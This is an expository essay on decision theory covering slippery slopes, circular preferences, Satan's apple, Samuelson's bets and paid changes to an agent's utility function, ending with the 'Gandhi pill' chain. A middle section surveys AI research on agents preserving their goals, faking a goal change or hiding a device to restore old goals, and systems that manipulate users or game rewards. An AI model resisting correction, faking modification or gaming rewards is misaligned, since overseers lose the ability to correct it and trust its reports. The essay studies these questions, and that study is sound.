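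The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) replies that these goals are graded rather than vague. Writers usually want a better book rather than a worse one, and weigh that against their free time, instead of aiming at a vague level of "good enough". Avoiding pain is also a graded goal. Where a goal really is all-or-nothing, Elson argues that the standard theory can still handle it. He describes a shepherd who needs 15 stones for a cairn, takes half an hour to move each one, and has ten hours of daylight. The shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours and still finish the cairn, but not for three. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he must start, but it is still false that he can always put it off.

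Elson replies that vagueness alone doesn't make the standard theory recommend disaster, but his reply is less complete if the increases in pain are truly imperceptible. He concedes that pain is bad only because of how it feels, so it is hard to justify refusing 10,000 dollars to avoid an increase that can't be felt. He leaves this part of the puzzle open.

Philosophers also disagree about whether circular preferences are irrational in themselves. The usual argument that they are is that other people can use them to drain an agent's money, as happened to Alex with his computers. Thoma (2017) replies in *Advice for the Steady* that an agent could keep such preferences and avoid the loss by acting against them, or changing them temporarily, at the crucial moment. She concludes that circular preferences are ruled out only for agents who want the way they are disposed to choose to remain stable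 over time and across contexts.

#### What a foresighted self-torturer would do

Even with circular preferences, foresight can keep the self-torturer out of agony. Suppose he thinks a rise of fewer than 300 settings is always worth the money and a rise of 300 or more never is. From any setting above 700, he will go on to 1,000, since that is fewer than 300 settings away. At 700 he foresees this and stops. From any setting between 401 and 699 he will go on to 700, so he stops at 400, and by the same reasoning he stops at 100. Starting from 0, he therefore turns the dial to 100 and keeps a million dollars. He would prefer to stop at 101, but he knows that if he went to 101 he would not stop until 400.

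If his limit were 200 settings instead of 300, the stopping places would be 800, 600, 400, 200 and 0. He would then refuse the first turn, even though he would like any setting from 1 to 199 better than 0. Where he stops also depends on the length of the dial, which has nothing to do with how much he minds pain. With a limit of 300 and a dial that went up to 1,050, he would stop at 150.

Sliding all the way to setting 1,000 in this example thus takes two failures, incoherent preferences and naive choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman's defence doesn't justify the slide either, since they agree that a rational self-torturer must stop before the end.

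### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a slide by an agent whose preferences are coherent. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a minute. She is banished from Eden if she eats infinitely many slices, but not if she eats only finitely many. Suppose the first slice is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the whole apple is worth 1, and that banishment is worth −1,000 to her.

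Eating any one slice can't turn a finite number of eaten slices into an infinite number. If Eve is going to eat infinitely many others, she will be banished whether or not she eats this one. If she isn't, she can eat this one and stay in Eden. Either way, she is better off eating it. The same is true of every slice, so she eats them all and ends up with 1 − 1,000 = −999. If she had stopped after the first twenty, she would have stayed in Eden and missed less than a millionth of the apple's value.

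Eve's selves all rank the outcomes the same way, unlike the late-night player's. Foresight doesn't help her, because eating is better whatever she predicts, and there is no last slice from which backward induction could start. The proof about consistent planners doesn't apply to her, because its first step has the planner pick the best plan. Eve has no best plan, since for any finite number of slices, one more would be better.

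This can't happen with a finite number of slices. Let U(k) be the value to Eve of having eaten the first k slices out of n. The value of eating all of them rather than none is

U(n) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(n) − U(n − 1)]

If each slice is worth eating when its turn comes, every bracket is positive, so the total is positive and eating them all is better than eating none. If eating them all is worse than eating none, at least one bracket must be negative, and an Eve with foresight won't eat them all. If there were ten slices and eating all ten got her banished, she would eat nine. The same sum shows why the self-torturer, who has only a thousand steps, can't have coherent preferences.

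With infinitely many slices, no single slice causes the loss. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes this as a discontinuity at infinity. As Eve eats more slices, her utility approaches 1, but the utility of eating all of them is −999. The paper notes that she can be exploited much like someone with circular preferences, although her own preferences have no obvious defect.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't think this counts against standard decision theory. Eve would avoid disaster if she could bind herself to stop after some number of slices, and they argue that a rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) suggests rejecting that defence, partly because it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Either way, Eve meets every condition for an idealised agent,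 so her case shows that such an agent can slide to the bottom if it faces infinitely many choices.

The choices can also be spread over endless time. An immortal wine owner whose bottle improved fast enough every year would always do better by waiting another year, and would never drink it. The sum above rules out this kind of slide for an agent with a finite number of decisions.

### A hundred good bets

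In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a bet with an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets win 5,000 dollars on average and have only about a 0.04 percent chance of losing money. But a problem arises if he is offered the bets one at a time and learns each result before the next offer.

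Suppose the colleague scores a gamble by its average winnings minus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. A single bet has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 150, so it scores −100 and he declines it. For a bundle of n bets, the average grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation in proportion to √n, so the bundle scores 50n − 150√n. A hundred bets score 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500, and any bundle of more than nine scores above zero.

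We can treat the colleague as a hundred selves, each of whom decides on one bet. The hundredth self faces a single bet, since the earlier results are already settled, and declines it. The ninety-ninth foresees this, so he also faces a single bet and declines it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier self, so the colleague turns down all hundred bets, although he would gladly have taken them as a bundle.

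The last two selves are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each would decline his own bet whatever the others did, although he would be glad for them to accept. Any earlier self would want to accept if he could count on at least two later ones to do so. But because the last two refuse, the self before them refuses too, and so on back to the first.

A naive colleague might choose each time between taking all the remaining bets and taking none, trusting his later selves to follow through. He would then accept the first 91 bets and decline the last nine, and would win 4,550 dollars on average, while the foresighted colleague wins nothing.

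Samuelson proved that these preferences conflict with expected utility theory, the rule the consistent planner followed in picking the plan with the highest expected score. Suppose the colleague would decline a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach. If he followed the rule, he would prefer 99 bets to 100, because he would decline the last bet however the others had turned out. He would prefer 98 to 99 for the same reason, and so on down to none, so he would decline the bundle. Someone who declines the bet only when poor can consistently want the bundle, but he would also start accepting single bets once he had won enough.

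The colleague therefore isn't an idealised agent in the sense used for the consistent planner, but it is less clear that he is irrational. His preferences aren't circular, because he gives each gamble a single score. His scoring rule is crude, and by following it he would reject even a free lottery ticket with a small chance of a large prize. But more careful theories of risk aversion also allow people to decline one bet and want many. Thoma argues that the principle these theories give up and the ban on circular preferences both bind only agents who want stable dispositions to choose.

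The colleague's problem is close to the reverse of a slippery slope. He refuses the first step because his later selves won't follow it up, whereas the worry on a slippery slope is that they will go too far. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker with the opposite pattern, who accepts the tiny risk from each cigarette but would reject the combined risk of a lifetime's smoking. Unless the colleague can hold to a resolution against his later preferences, his remedy is to give up control of the later decisions. By his own scoring, he should be willing to pay up to 3,500 dollars for someone to accept all hundred bets on his behalf.

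## When an agent accepts payment to change its utility function

The pills change how the pacifist ranks whole courses of life, whereas the soldier's drug use changed his cravings but not his ranking. We need to know when a rational agent would accept one such pill before we can work out where a series of them would lead.

### Why an agent would normally refuse

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for refusing in *The basic AI drives* (2008). The paper is about AI systems that can rewrite themselves, but the argument applies to any agent that can change its own goals. Such an agent uses its present utility function to decide what to do, including whether to change that function. Changing it would normally serve the agent's present goals worse, because the agent would then pursue different ones. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the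 paper, Omohundro mentions a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. The altered agent might be content, but the agent has to decide whether to change while it still loves books and doesn't want them burned.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are picked at random. Omohundro lists three cases in which an agent might still change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by valuing the time during which the function stored inside the agent equals zero. The agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, or it might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let its enemies know, so that they leave it alone. In this last case, the agent gets something valuable in return for the change.

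### The price of a change

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, state the general rule. A rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as measured by its current one. Let U be the current function and V the new one. If the agent refuses, it will bring about some outcome R. If it accepts, its successor will take the payment, act on V, and bring about some outcome A. The agent should accept if

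U(A) > U(R)

The agent needs V to predict what its successor will do, but V has no say in whether the result is good.

Suppose a philanthropist has $100 million and cares only about how much money goes to mosquito nets. An opera house offers her a payment to take a pill that will make her care about opera too. Afterwards she will spend a share w of all her money on opera and the rest on nets. (She would do this if her new utility function were (1 − w) log n + w log o, where n is spending on nets and o is spending on opera.) With a payment of m million dollars, she should accept if

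(1 − w)(100 + m) > 100, or m > 100w / (1 − w)

| Share that will go to opera | Payment she must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1.01 million |
| 10% | $11.1 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 90% | $900 million |
| 100% | No payment is enough |

If the opera house offers her $25 million for a 10 percent share, she will accept. She would spend all of the money on nets if her values stayed the same. Her successor will divert $12.5 million to opera, but nets still gain $12.5 million.

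No payment can persuade her to convert completely, because her successor would spend all of it on opera. The opera house can avoid this problem by buying the nets itself. She then loses only the share w of her original $100 million that goes to opera, so the opera house must spend just over $10 million on nets to get a 10 percent share, and just over $100 million to convert her completely. An agent should therefore ask for payment in a form that its successor can't redirect.

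The same rule explains the pacifist's choices in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. He refuses $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer, but accepts $1 million to take one that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to kill, since he could give the money to charity. Suppose $1 million saves 200 lives, and he minds committing one murder as much as 1,000 other deaths. If the weaker pill adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will kill someone, he minds that risk as much as one death, and the money saves 200 lives. If the stronger pill would lead to 100 murders, he minds that as much as 100,000 deaths. He refuses it for $1 million but would take it for $1 billion, provided the charity gets the money first. A pacifist who thought that no number of lives saved could justify any added risk of murder would refuse even the weaker pill, and could still be perfectly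 rational.

The payment can be a concession instead of money. Suppose the neighbour who would widen any footpath into a road took a pill that made him like a footpath best. If the landowner could see that he had taken it, the landowner would let him have a footpath, because the pill, like the deposit, would keep him from widening it. The neighbour would then have a footpath instead of an empty field, which is an improvement even by his old ranking.

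Paying an agent to change its utility function works only if the other party can tell that the change is real. Miller and colleagues point out that the agent would do even better by faking the change, or by hiding a device that later restores its old utility function. The other party therefore has reason to demand evidence. So does the agent's successor (the agent after the change), which doesn't want to change back and may search itself for anything its predecessor left behind. The resources spent on these precautions reduce what the change is worth to both sides.

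### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a theorem that at first seems to rule out paid changes. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and picks its utility function for the next step, then receives an observation. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores, with discount factor γ.

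The sum depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future and on how it predicts its later choices. The paper compares three possibilities:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present function, and predicts its later actions as if its present policy would still be choosing them.
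- A **realistic** agent also scores the future with its present function, but predicts what its altered self would actually do.

In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Making this change is the best possible action for a hedonistic agent, because it would then get the maximum score forever, a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, even if it never won another game. An ignorant agent assumes it would keep playing just as well after the change, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. A realistic agent sees that its successor would have no reason to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

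By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modified itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that it still makes only harmless changes. Their guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to.

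A realistic philanthropist would still take $25 million to give opera a 10 percent share. The theorem doesn't apply to her because it assumes that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable if nobody else can see or respond to the agent's internal workings. But it fails if the opera house checks whether she has taken the pill before paying her. If taking the pill had no effect on whether she was paid, she would have no reason to take it.

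The three kinds of agent would ask very different prices to change their utility functions. For a 10 percent change, the realistic philanthropist wants more than $11.1 million. An ignorant philanthropist, who is naive in the sense used earlier, would take one dollar, because she expects to spend it on nets along with the rest of her money. A hedonistic philanthropist cares about how satisfied her successor will be, so she might even pay for the pill if it made her successor easier to please.

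*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2025 paper on designing goals that accept updates, offers a test for the incentive that the theorem leaves out. The test compares what an agent expects to achieve, by its current goal, if it changes that goal and if it keeps it. Wherever changing the goal does better, the test lowers the value of changing it to the value of keeping it. If this alters the agent's set of best actions, the agent had an incentive to change its goal. With the $25 million offer, accepting leads to $112.5 million for nets and refusing leads to $100 million. Lowering the first figure to $100 million turns a preference for accepting into a tie, so the agent had an incentive to change its goal. With an offer of $5 million, accepting leads to only $94.5 million, so the test changes nothing.

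*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that modifications that raise an agent's expected utility can also damage its ability to learn from later feedback. An idealised agent would include this damage in its price, but the damage is easy to overlook, and an agent that underestimated it would accept too little payment.

### Which utility function should judge the change?

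The realistic agent is cautious because it judges the future by its present utility function. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, denies that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals in this way. Its argument concerns means-rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends. An agent that abandons a goal today will fail to achieve it tomorrow, but by then it will no longer be the agent's goal. The agent therefore never fails to pursue a goal while it has that goal.

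Some philosophers already allow people to resolve this kind of incoherence by giving up the end. On the "wide-scope" view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing the means are necessary. One objection is that these options don't all seem equally rational.

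A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because she is choosing to prevent the wall from being blue while she still wants it to be. One of the paper's authors answers that an agent can foresee a failure and consider it irrelevant, because the goal will no longer be its own.

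The disagreement depends on what Marian wants. She loses something by not pressing the button if she wants the wall to be blue on Tuesday, but not if she only wants to avoid failing at whatever she wants at the time. An idealised agent's utility function ranks outcomes, including those that occur after its preferences have changed, so the agent is like Marian in the first case. The paper may be right that an agent could have goals of the second kind, but such an agent would have no reason to demand payment for giving them up.

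#### Decision problems with changing rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal framework for choices that alter preferences. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores the results. The paper's version adds a variable, θ, for a person's state of mind. Actions can change θ, and θ determines which reward function the person has. The paper is about AI systems that serve people, but the framework can also describe an agent that alters itself.

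Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories and turn him into a believer. As he is now, he would never want to see them. As a believer, he would always want to. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if, as here, no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight ways to choose a policy anyway:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main drawback |
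|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Favours making later selves easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self | Ignores all objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can lock in early preferences or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without any influence | Gives up on improving on that natural course |
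| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, provided the natural course stays the same | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The self at the present step, ignoring the future | Harmful influence can pay off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One self singled out as correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

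Real-time reward resembles the hedonistic agent's rule. Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he objects, but each later one scores +100. The total over three steps is +100, so the system turns him into a believer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe the same problem in a robot that serves drinks at a concert. It gains a point for serving someone with an over-18 wristband and loses one for serving anyone else. It also hands out the wristbands, so it gives one to everybody. Their methods aim to make an agent indifferent to which reward function will apply, so that it neither resists a switch nor tries to cause one. In the philanthropist's case, a payment of exactly $11.1 million would have this effect.

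Initial reward resembles the realistic agent's rule, and it leaves Bob alone. But if Bob were already a believer, it would keep him one and even reconvert him if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues also adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. His initial preferences imply that the system should make him a poet and keep him writing, even though he would then score every period at −10.

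#### Averaging over selves

A compromise is to give every self some weight. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a view of this kind, in which a person decides by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

Suppose an agent's present utility function assigns 10 to refusing an offer and 6 to accepting it, while the altered function would assign 2 to refusing and 9 to accepting. With equal weights, refusing averages 6 and accepting averages 7.5, so the agent should accept. But halving all of the altered function's scores, which would leave its preferences unchanged, would make the averages 5.5 for refusing and 5.25 for accepting, so the agent should refuse. The view therefore needs a common scale for measuring different selves' utilities.

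It also has to settle which selves count. If the agent refuses, the altered self will never exist, so counting only selves that will exist gives refusing a score of 10, which is higher than 7.5. Any rule that gives weight to future selves gives the agent some reason to become easier to please, although less than a hedonistic agent has.

For many paid changes, it makes no difference which utility function is used to evaluate them. If the payment is extra money that the successor is free to spend, the successor could always do what the original agent would have done after refusing, so if it does something else, it must like the result at least as much. The philanthropist who accepts $25 million for a 10 percent change is therefore better off by both her old and new utility functions, and by any weighted average of the two. The choice of function matters when the offer is too low. At $5 million,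 her successor would be glad she had accepted, but nets would get less money than if she had refused.

The match fails when the agent accepts payment for a change that makes its successor unhappy. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only to produce paperclips and expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips so that enemies who want to hurt it will produce them. The change serves its original utility function but leaves it much worse off under the new one.

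None of this proves that the present utility function has more authority than later ones. But an agent that judged every change by the function it would have afterwards could never regard a change of values as a loss in itself. The pacifist's slippery slope is a problem only for an agent that cares now about what its successors will do, so the present function is the relevant one for deciding whether such an agent has reason to fear a first pill.

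### Payment for becoming irrational

The philanthropist is as rational after taking the pill as before. One reply to the puzzle about the alien instead proposed rewarding the alien for becoming less rational. The acceptance rule still applies, but the less rational successor may fail even by its own standards.

Suppose an idealised agent has the same computer game as the late-night player. Playing on after midnight would do it more harm than good, so it would normally go to bed. Someone offers to pay it to have a present bias of β = 0.5 until morning. With that bias, it would play all 36 blocks and lose 1 on each, so it should accept any payment worth more than 36. If it accepts, it will still be playing at sunrise, like the human player, but it will have foreseen the loss and been paid more than enough to cover it.

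An agent needs to take more care when the payment is for acquiring circular preferences. A persistent trader could keep trading computers with someone like Alex, round and round the circle, until he had no money left, including the payment. As with complete conversion to opera, the agent should insist on a reward that its successor can't give away.

Sometimes the irrationality itself brings the reward. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being known to be rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict. Parfit developed the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. The robber sees that threats no longer influence the man, so he has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug,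 even though his actions under its influence are irrational.

An agent can often achieve the same thing by changing its values, without becoming less rational. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly acquires an intense dislike of receiving less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both acquire it, they get nothing. The homeowner could likewise have given himself an overwhelming aversion to obeying threats, if he could have made the robber believe it.

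Parfit's drug soon wears off, so the man is back to normal before he has to decide whether to take another dose. But the philanthropist's pill is permanent, so if the opera house makes her a second offer, she will judge it by the utility function the opera house has already paid her to adopt.

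## A chain of paid changes, and where it stops

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* follows a series of such offers to its end. The pacifist in the post is a fictional Gandhi, who takes the first pill for $1 million. The buyer then offers him another $1 million for each additional pill until he refuses. If his reluctance to kill starts at 100 and each pill removes one point, a hundred pills would leave him with no objection to killing anyone.

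The original Gandhi might decide that $5 million is worth a loss of five points, because 95 is the lowest level at which he can be sure of still acting on his ideals. But it is Gandhi at 95 who decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he is slightly less attached to pacifism. Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing at most five more points.

If the selves are naive, Gandhi first plans to take five pills and stop at 95. After one pill he is at 99 and would be happy to go down to 94. At 50 he plans to stop at 45. He always expects to stop within five pills but keeps taking the next one, so he ends up at 0 with $100 million. The original Gandhi would much rather have taken no pills. Yet every self had coherent preferences and no present bias, and was mistaken only about what the next self would do.

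### Why each self has to tolerate five more points

The pills wouldn't have this effect if they only made Gandhi care a little less about killing. Suppose he weighs each $1 million payment against the extra harm he might do. The original Gandhi would pay $0.18 million to avoid the harm that the first pill adds, $0.36 million for the second, and so on, up to $0.90 million for the fifth and $1.08 million for the sixth. He therefore wants five pills. After taking them he cares 5 percent less, so he puts the harm from the sixth at 0.95 × 1.08, or $1.026 million. This is still more than the payment, so he stops at 95 even if he is naive. If each pill removed two points instead of one, he would take the sixth pill but refuse the seventh.

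A naive Gandhi slides to the bottom only if his preferred stopping point keeps moving ahead of him. If each pill lowered it by only half a point, he would catch up with it after ten pills, at 90. In Alexander's version, each pill lowers it by a full point, because Gandhi measures the loss from his current level and not from the original 100. Alexander thinks real slopes are like this when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests the Catholic Church may fear that giving up one traditional practice would make people respect tradition less and want to give up more.

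### What foresighted selves do

Backward induction shows what would happen if the selves could predict one another, which Alexander doesn't work out. Assume that each self would most like to take five more pills, then four, three, two, one and none, and ranks any loss of more than five points below taking none, however much money he is offered.

At 0 there is nothing left to lose. The selves at 1 to 5 will go all the way to 0, since none of them loses more than five points by it. The self at 6 would lose six, so he refuses. The selves at 7 to 11 can now count on stopping at 6, and they take the pills. The self at 12 would also end at 6, which is one point too far, so he refuses. The pattern repeats up to 100:

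| Reluctance | Where taking a pill would lead | Total loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 to 5 | Take it |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | Refuse |
| 7 to 11 | 6 | 1 to 5 | Take it |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | Refuse |
| … | … | … | … |
| 91 to 95 | 90 | 1 to 5 | Take it |
| 96 | 90 | 6 | Refuse |
| 97 to 100 | 96 | 1 to 4 | Take it |

Every multiple of six is a stable state, a simple case of a general result about choices that change who will choose next. Gandhi takes four pills, stops at 96 and keeps $4 million. He would like a fifth pill, but he knows that at 95 he would go on to 90. If the buyer comes back the next day, he will refuse again, because refusing a pill doesn't change his preferences.

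With an enforceable limit, he could have taken five pills, so the lack of a limit costs him $1 million, but he keeps his pacifism. The cost is larger from other starting points. If he had started at 96, he would have refused every pill, even though he would have liked any number from one to five better than none.

In general, if Gandhi has n points to lose and each self tolerates a loss of k, the number of pills he takes is the remainder when n is divided by k + 1. Here n is 100 and k is 5, so he takes four. A more tolerant Gandhi may therefore take fewer pills. If each self tolerated a loss of nine points, the stable states would be the multiples of ten, and he would refuse the first pill. The number of pills on offer also matters. Gandhi takes all the pills if he knows the buyer has only five, but refuses every one if he knows there are six. A buyer with six could therefore get him to take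 five by destroying one in front of him.

Alexander notes that it is tempting to say Gandhi shouldn't take even the first pill. One commenter on the post reasoned that deciding to take one step amounts to deciding to go all the way. That is correct if Gandhi's later selves are naive, and a foresighted Gandhi who knew they would be naive would refuse the first pill. But if his later selves are foresighted too, the first pill leads only to 96.

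Foresight did not help the late-night player with the game by his bed, but it helps Gandhi because taking each pill causes him to take the next ones. If he refuses at 96, he also prevents everything that would have followed.

### Consistent planning and the potential addict

Gandhi's decision to take four pills is an example of what Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called consistent planning. Strotz describes a person who keeps abandoning his plans because of the way he discounts the future. Such a person can commit himself in advance, or he can choose the best of the plans that he will actually carry out. Gandhi would most like to take five pills, but he wouldn't carry out that plan. He would carry out a plan to take none or a plan to take four, and he prefers four. An oath or a deposit might let him carry out the plan to take five.

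Strotz compared the selves of one person to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother decides how to share out the income from an estate, then dies. Knowing that the next brother will have different favourites, he might set up an irrevocable trust, or be especially generous to his own favourites while he can. Gandhi has more control than the brothers, because each of his selves stays in charge until he accepts the money, whereas Strotz's person changes just because time passes.

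In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a two-step case, the potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then give it up. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to continue. He becomes an addict if he is naive, but never tries the drug if he foresees this change. Becker and Murphy's soldier would not have this problem, because his ranking never changes. Lotito notes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Hammond's papers of 1976 and 1977 generalised the earlier work on changing preferences, but still left out risk and uncertainty.

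The potential addict is like a Gandhi with two points to lose and a tolerance of one. He refuses because his two points, divided by his tolerance plus one, leave no remainder. If there were three steps and each self welcomed one more but not two, he would take the first step and stop. Two-step examples, including the footpath and the road, can therefore make refusal look more common than it is on longer slopes.

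Some philosophers would say that Gandhi can resolve to take five pills and keep to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this view, including Michael Bratman's, which is that a rational planner should, other things equal, avoid changing a plan in ways they will later regret. This works well for the self-torturer, who would regret going on to the end, but it doesn't help Gandhi much, because by the time he reaches 90 the pills may have removed any regret about passing 95.

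David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that a rational agent follows whatever way of deliberating best serves its concerns, even when this requires an act that doesn't serve them. A Gandhi who reliably kept his resolutions would get the fifth million, and Gandhi at 95 is presumably glad to have it. But Gandhi at 95 would do even better by dropping the original resolution and making his own, to stop at 90. Gauthier and McClennen therefore have to explain why he should be bound by a plan that his earlier self made with different values.

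### Thinking only part of the way ahead

The table for foresighted selves assumes that each self correctly predicts what all the later ones will do. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes how a present-biased agent could reach such predictions from a naive plan. She works out how selves with that plan would really behave, revises the plan in response, and repeats this with each revised plan until it stops changing. The paper proves that a finite number of rounds is enough in the problems it studies, and that longer problems take more rounds.

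On Gandhi's slope this procedure takes 32 rounds. If every self stops reasoning earlier, the results are erratic:

| Rounds of reasoning | What Gandhi does, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Slides to 0 |
| 1 | Refuses the first pill |
| 2 | Slides to 6 |
| 3 | Refuses the first pill |
| 4 | Slides to 12 |
| … | … |
| 30 | Slides to 90 |
| 31 | Refuses the first pill |
| 32 or more | Stops at 96 |

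After one round, Gandhi sees that naive selves would go down to 0, so he refuses. After two rounds, he expects the self at 99 to reason the same way and refuse, so he thinks he can safely take one pill. But the self at 99 thinks the same about the self at 98, and so on down to 6. Gandhi stops at 6, where the next self really would go on to 0, so a little foresight can leave him almost as badly off as none.

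A single mistake does less damage. Suppose all the selves are foresighted except the one at 96, who wrongly expects his successor to stop. He takes the pill, and Gandhi ends up at 90, where the next foresighted self refuses. If the self at 97 had foreseen the mistake, he would have refused, and Gandhi would have stopped at 97.

### Uncertain pills and growing tolerance

Gandhi may also be unsure what a pill will do. Suppose each pill has a one-in-ten chance of removing two points instead of one. A pill taken at 97 will probably bring him to 96, where he would stop, but it might bring him to 95, and then he would continue to about 90. If every self regards a loss of more than five points as a catastrophe, he won't take that risk, so 97 becomes a stable state too. The same happens at 91 and 90, and at each pair below. Starting from 100, Gandhi has a 91 percent chance of stopping at 97, one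 point earlier than he would without the uncertainty, and a 9 percent chance of stopping at 96.

Gandhi can go further if his selves worry less about losing too much. Suppose each self considers too large a loss only as bad as being $5 million poorer. The pill is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or $0.4 million, to the self at 97, so he takes it. Starting from 100, Gandhi now has about a one-in-eleven chance of jumping over 96 and ending at 90 or lower, and just under a 1 percent chance of ending at 84 or lower. If he ends that low, he has lost a reasonable gamble, like the homeowner who found rot in her wall.

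Less reluctant selves might also tolerate larger losses. Suppose the tolerance is five points at 100 and rises by one for every ten points lost, so that it is ten at 50. The stable states, worked out from the bottom up, are then 14, 27, 39, 50, 60, 69, 77, 84, 91 and 97. They are further apart lower down, so a mistake there would lead to a larger loss, but Gandhi still stops after three pills, at 97.

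In a more extreme case, the selves at 50 and below no longer care how far they go. Anyone who reaches 50 will continue to 0, so the self at 51 refuses the next pill. The stable states above 51 are again six points apart, at 57, 63 and so on up to 99, and Gandhi takes one pill. If the selves stop caring at 51 instead, the stable states are 52, 58 and so on up to 100, and he takes none. So whether the first pill is safe depends on exactly what selves about fifty pills away would do.

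### When there is no last pill

One commenter pointed out that a pill that takes Gandhi's reluctance from 95 to 94 removes one percentage point, not 1 percent. If each pill removed 1 percent of his remaining reluctance, a hundred pills would leave him with 37 percent of his original reluctance, and no number of pills would bring it to 0. If the buyer also never ran out of pills, there would be no last choice from which to reason backward.

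A self who tolerates losing up to 5 percent of his own reluctance would accept five more pills but not six, since five remove 4.9 percent and six remove 5.9 percent. Suppose the selves all expect that Gandhi will stop after four pills and, if he doesn't, that he will stop after ten, sixteen, and so on. The self who has taken four refuses a fifth because he expects it to lead to the tenth, which is six more pills. Any self who had taken between five and nine would continue to ten, so everyone's expectations are correct.

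But they would also be correct if the selves expected stops after five pills, eleven, seventeen and so on, or after none, six, twelve and so on. There are six such patterns, one for each number of pills, from none to five, after which the chain starting from the original Gandhi might end. In each, the stopping places are exactly six pills apart. If they were five apart, a self at one stopping place would willingly go on to the next, so a rule such as "stop at every fifth pill" would not hold. If they were seven apart, the self one pill past a stopping place would be six pills from the next and would refuse to go on, which would make his own position a stopping place too.

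The selves now face a coordination problem, since each should follow the pattern the others expect, but they disagree about which pattern is best. The original Gandhi wants to stop after five pills. The self who has taken five wants to stop after ten, as in the pattern with stops at four, ten and sixteen. None of the six patterns is better than another for every self, and the selves' preferences don't determine which one they will follow. A focal point might, if all of them recognised it.

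Economists have also found multiple equilibria in the game between a present-biased addict's selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin had concluded that people who fully understand their self-control problems are more prone to addiction than people who don't notice them. López (2004), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, traced this odd result to their choice of equilibrium. The result disappears in other equilibria, which are better for the person.

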